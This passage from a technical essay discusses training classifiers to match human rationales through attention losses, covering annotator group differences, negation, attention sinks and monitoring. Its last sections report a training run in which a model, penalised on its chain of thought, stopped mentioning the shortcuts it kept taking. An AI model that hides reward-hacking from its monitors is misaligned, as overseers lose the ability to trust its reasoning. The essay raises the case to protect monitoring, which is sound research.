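People can disagree about whether a rationale is right. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected labels and rationales from 744 people in six groups of equal size, defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). Researchers usually give annotators the correct label and ask them to justify it, but explaining someone else's choice is error-prone, so Jakobsen and colleagues let people choose their own label. They compared rationales only for texts where all six groups had chosen the same label.

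For one question about where you would find people standing in a line outside, the right answer is a bus depot. One person might choose it because of "people standing" and another because of "a line outside". In the sentiment datasets, younger Black annotators agreed least with the other groups about which words to mark.

Sixteen models trained only on labels also matched some groups' reasons better than others'. On sentiment, they generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, though younger white annotators were an exception on film reviews. The F1 gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054, and the mean F1 was only 0.29. How often a model agreed with a group's labels didn't predict how well it matched the group's reasons, so ordinary accuracy scores would miss the gap. Each text had just one annotator per group, so part of the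 gap may come from differences between individuals. The common-sense questions showed no large differences between groups.

In most of these tests, larger models also matched the human marks less closely, although they tended to classify more accurately. A closer match therefore doesn't always mean a better model.

Jakobsen and colleagues didn't train models on these rationales, but an attention loss would presumably favour whichever group supplied most of the marks. Suppose eight annotators from one group mark "superb" and two from another mark "convincing". A majority vote gives "convincing" a target of zero. Averaging all ten annotators gives it 0.2, and averaging within each group first gives it 0.5. The right choice depends on whose reasons the classifier should follow, and a developer can only make it if the dataset records who the annotators were.

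### When the missing word is "not"

Suppose a list of sentiment words produces the rationale for "not superb", and marks only "superb". Take a simple model with one attention layer and no mixing between words. "Superb" is worth +1 towards a positive label and "not" is worth −3. If $a$ is the share of attention on "superb" and "not" gets the rest, the score is

$$a - 3(1 - a) = 4a - 3$$

and the logistic function turns it into a probability. The model correctly calls the phrase negative as long as $a$ is below 0.75. But the KL divergence from the target is $-\ln a$, which keeps falling until all the attention is on "superb". With both losses, training minimises

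$$\ln\left(1 + e^{4a-3}\right) - \lambda \ln a$$

| $\lambda$ | Attention on "superb" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Above $\lambda = 1.5$, the attention loss makes the model misclassify a phrase it could otherwise get right.

In the example, training can change only the attention. A transformer could still classify correctly by mixing "not" into the hidden state at "superb", as in the "great?" example, but its attention map would then omit "not", even though that word determined the answer.

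Models differ in how much they use the words outside the rationale. On the tasks Kamp and colleagues studied, BERT generally became less confident in the label when given only the rationale, while ModernBERT generally became more confident. Some of this difference may come from how each model handles broken sentences.

Marking larger units helps because a whole sentence includes its negation. When Carton and colleagues made their extractor select whole sentences, accuracy rose by about 1.5 points on MultiRC, with no clear effect on FEVER. A developer can also write a few hundred pairs like "superb" and "not superb" and check that the prediction still changes within each pair at the chosen $\lambda$.

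### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention on an attention sink, such as BERT's separator token or the first token of a text. Sinks add almost nothing to a head's output, so this attention looks wasted, and a rationale loss penalizes it.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that, in generative models, the first token's key vector has a small norm but points in much the same direction as the queries. The token therefore gets a high attention score. Its value vector also has a small norm, so the attention it receives adds little to the output.

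*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) works out the consequence. Let $a_0$ be the weight on the sink, and treat the sink's value vector as zero. The head's output is then

$$\sum_{j \ge 0} a_j v_j \approx (1 - a_0) \sum_{j \ge 1} \tilde a_j v_j, \qquad \tilde a_j = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_0}$$

The sum on the right is what the head would output without the sink. With 0.9 of the attention on the sink, the head adds only a tenth of that. The sink therefore lets a head scale down its output when the text contains nothing relevant to it, even though its weights have to sum to 1. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this protects the model from over-mixing, where repeated averaging makes the hidden states of different tokens too similar.

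A sink is never part of the rationale, so its target is zero. When it holds 0.9 of the attention, the KL divergence pushes its weight down more strongly than any other token's. If that weight falls to 0.1, the factor in front of the sum rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A head that had contributed almost nothing on this text then contributes at nearly full strength, whatever its function.

Removing attention sinks from a trained model can severely hurt its performance. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), which argues that some tasks require a sink, cites earlier work in which performance collapsed when a model generating long texts dropped its sink tokens from memory. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) tested a milder intervention on two models that process audio and video, setting the strongest dimension of each sink's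 key to zero. Attention moved to other tokens as intended, but both models scored worse.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a different result for vision-language models. Removing a sink among the visual tokens moved its attention to the sink in the text, not to the relevant part of the image, and the answers stayed nearly the same. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that both results could be true because the model as a whole may depend on the first token even though many individual sink heads do little for the task.

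All of these experiments change a model that has finished training, whereas an attention loss gives the model time to adapt. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) provides some evidence on training from a small eight-layer transformer. When the loss covered every position in the text, the first token got 31.6% of the attention. When it covered only the answer, with the same data and random seeds, the first token got 4.9%. Recall was about the same, at 32.0% and 33.3%. The size of the sink varied between seeds from 9% to 46% with the full-text loss, but was always about 5% with the answer-only loss.

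So a model can learn to work without a large attention sink, at least on a task where it succeeds only a third of the time. But this model never developed a large sink, whereas a rationale loss has to remove sinks that long pretraining has built into the rest of the network, which is probably harder.

The closest evidence from attention supervision comes from Stacey and colleagues, who found that supervising three heads worked better than supervising all twelve. Punctuation can serve as a sink in models like BERT, and supervising all twelve heads left punctuation with almost no attention, so losing the sinks may be part of the reason.

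Supervising fewer heads is the simplest remedy. A developer can also exempt the sink by applying the loss to the rescaled weights $\tilde a_j$. These don't depend on the sink's score, so the gradient on that score is zero. The drawback, as with EASE's rescaling, is that a head can match the target while giving the relevant tokens very little attention.

Changing the architecture is another option. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes adding a "register" token that serves only to absorb excess attention, and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* mentions a 2023 proposal to add a constant to the softmax denominator, so that all of a head's weights can approach zero. Neither would help if the loss still trained the model to put all its attention on the marked words.

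### Losing attention as a check

In an ordinary classifier, heavy attention to "Harlow" is an imperfect but useful warning of a shortcut. Suppose 20% of a developer's classifiers rely on a shortcut, and attention looks suspicious in 70% of those and in 10% of the rest. Then a classifier whose attention looks fine has about an 8% chance of relying on a shortcut.

Now suppose the developer trains every classifier to match rationales, and attention looks fine in 98% of the classifiers that rely on a shortcut and 98% of those that don't. If the training removed none of the shortcuts, a classifier that passes the check still has a 20% chance of relying on one. If it removed some, the chance is lower, but the developer can't tell from the attention how much lower.

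The clearest measurement of this effect comes from written reasoning rather than attention. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

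*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% drop was in words associated with shortcuts, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Anyone who monitored only the vocabulary would have seen a big improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

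This episode can't be used to predict how attention responds to a loss. Google's penalty discouraged the model from mentioning something bad, whereas a rationale loss encourages attention to something good and does not reward taking more shortcuts. In both cases, though, training acts directly on the signal people would have used to check the model. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer who depends on attention maps for monitoring could likewise leave attention out of the loss.

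Many developers don't depend on them, though. Someone who only wants a classifier that works on other directors' films can reasonably give up attention as evidence if another measure replaces it. The reviews with flipped punctuation that Herrewijnen and colleagues used are a good example of such a measure, because the loss never involved them.

A developer has to keep the replacement measure out of the tuning as well as the loss. Suppose they try 20 values of $\lambda$ and keep the model with the best score on a deletion test. If all 20 models are equally good and the scores have a random error of 3 points (one standard deviation), the best score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. Retesting the chosen model on new texts would correct this if the error comes from the choice of texts. It wouldn't help if the model had merely learned to react to deleted words. That is a reason to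 also keep a different kind of test, such as one with a reversed shortcut, out of the model selection.
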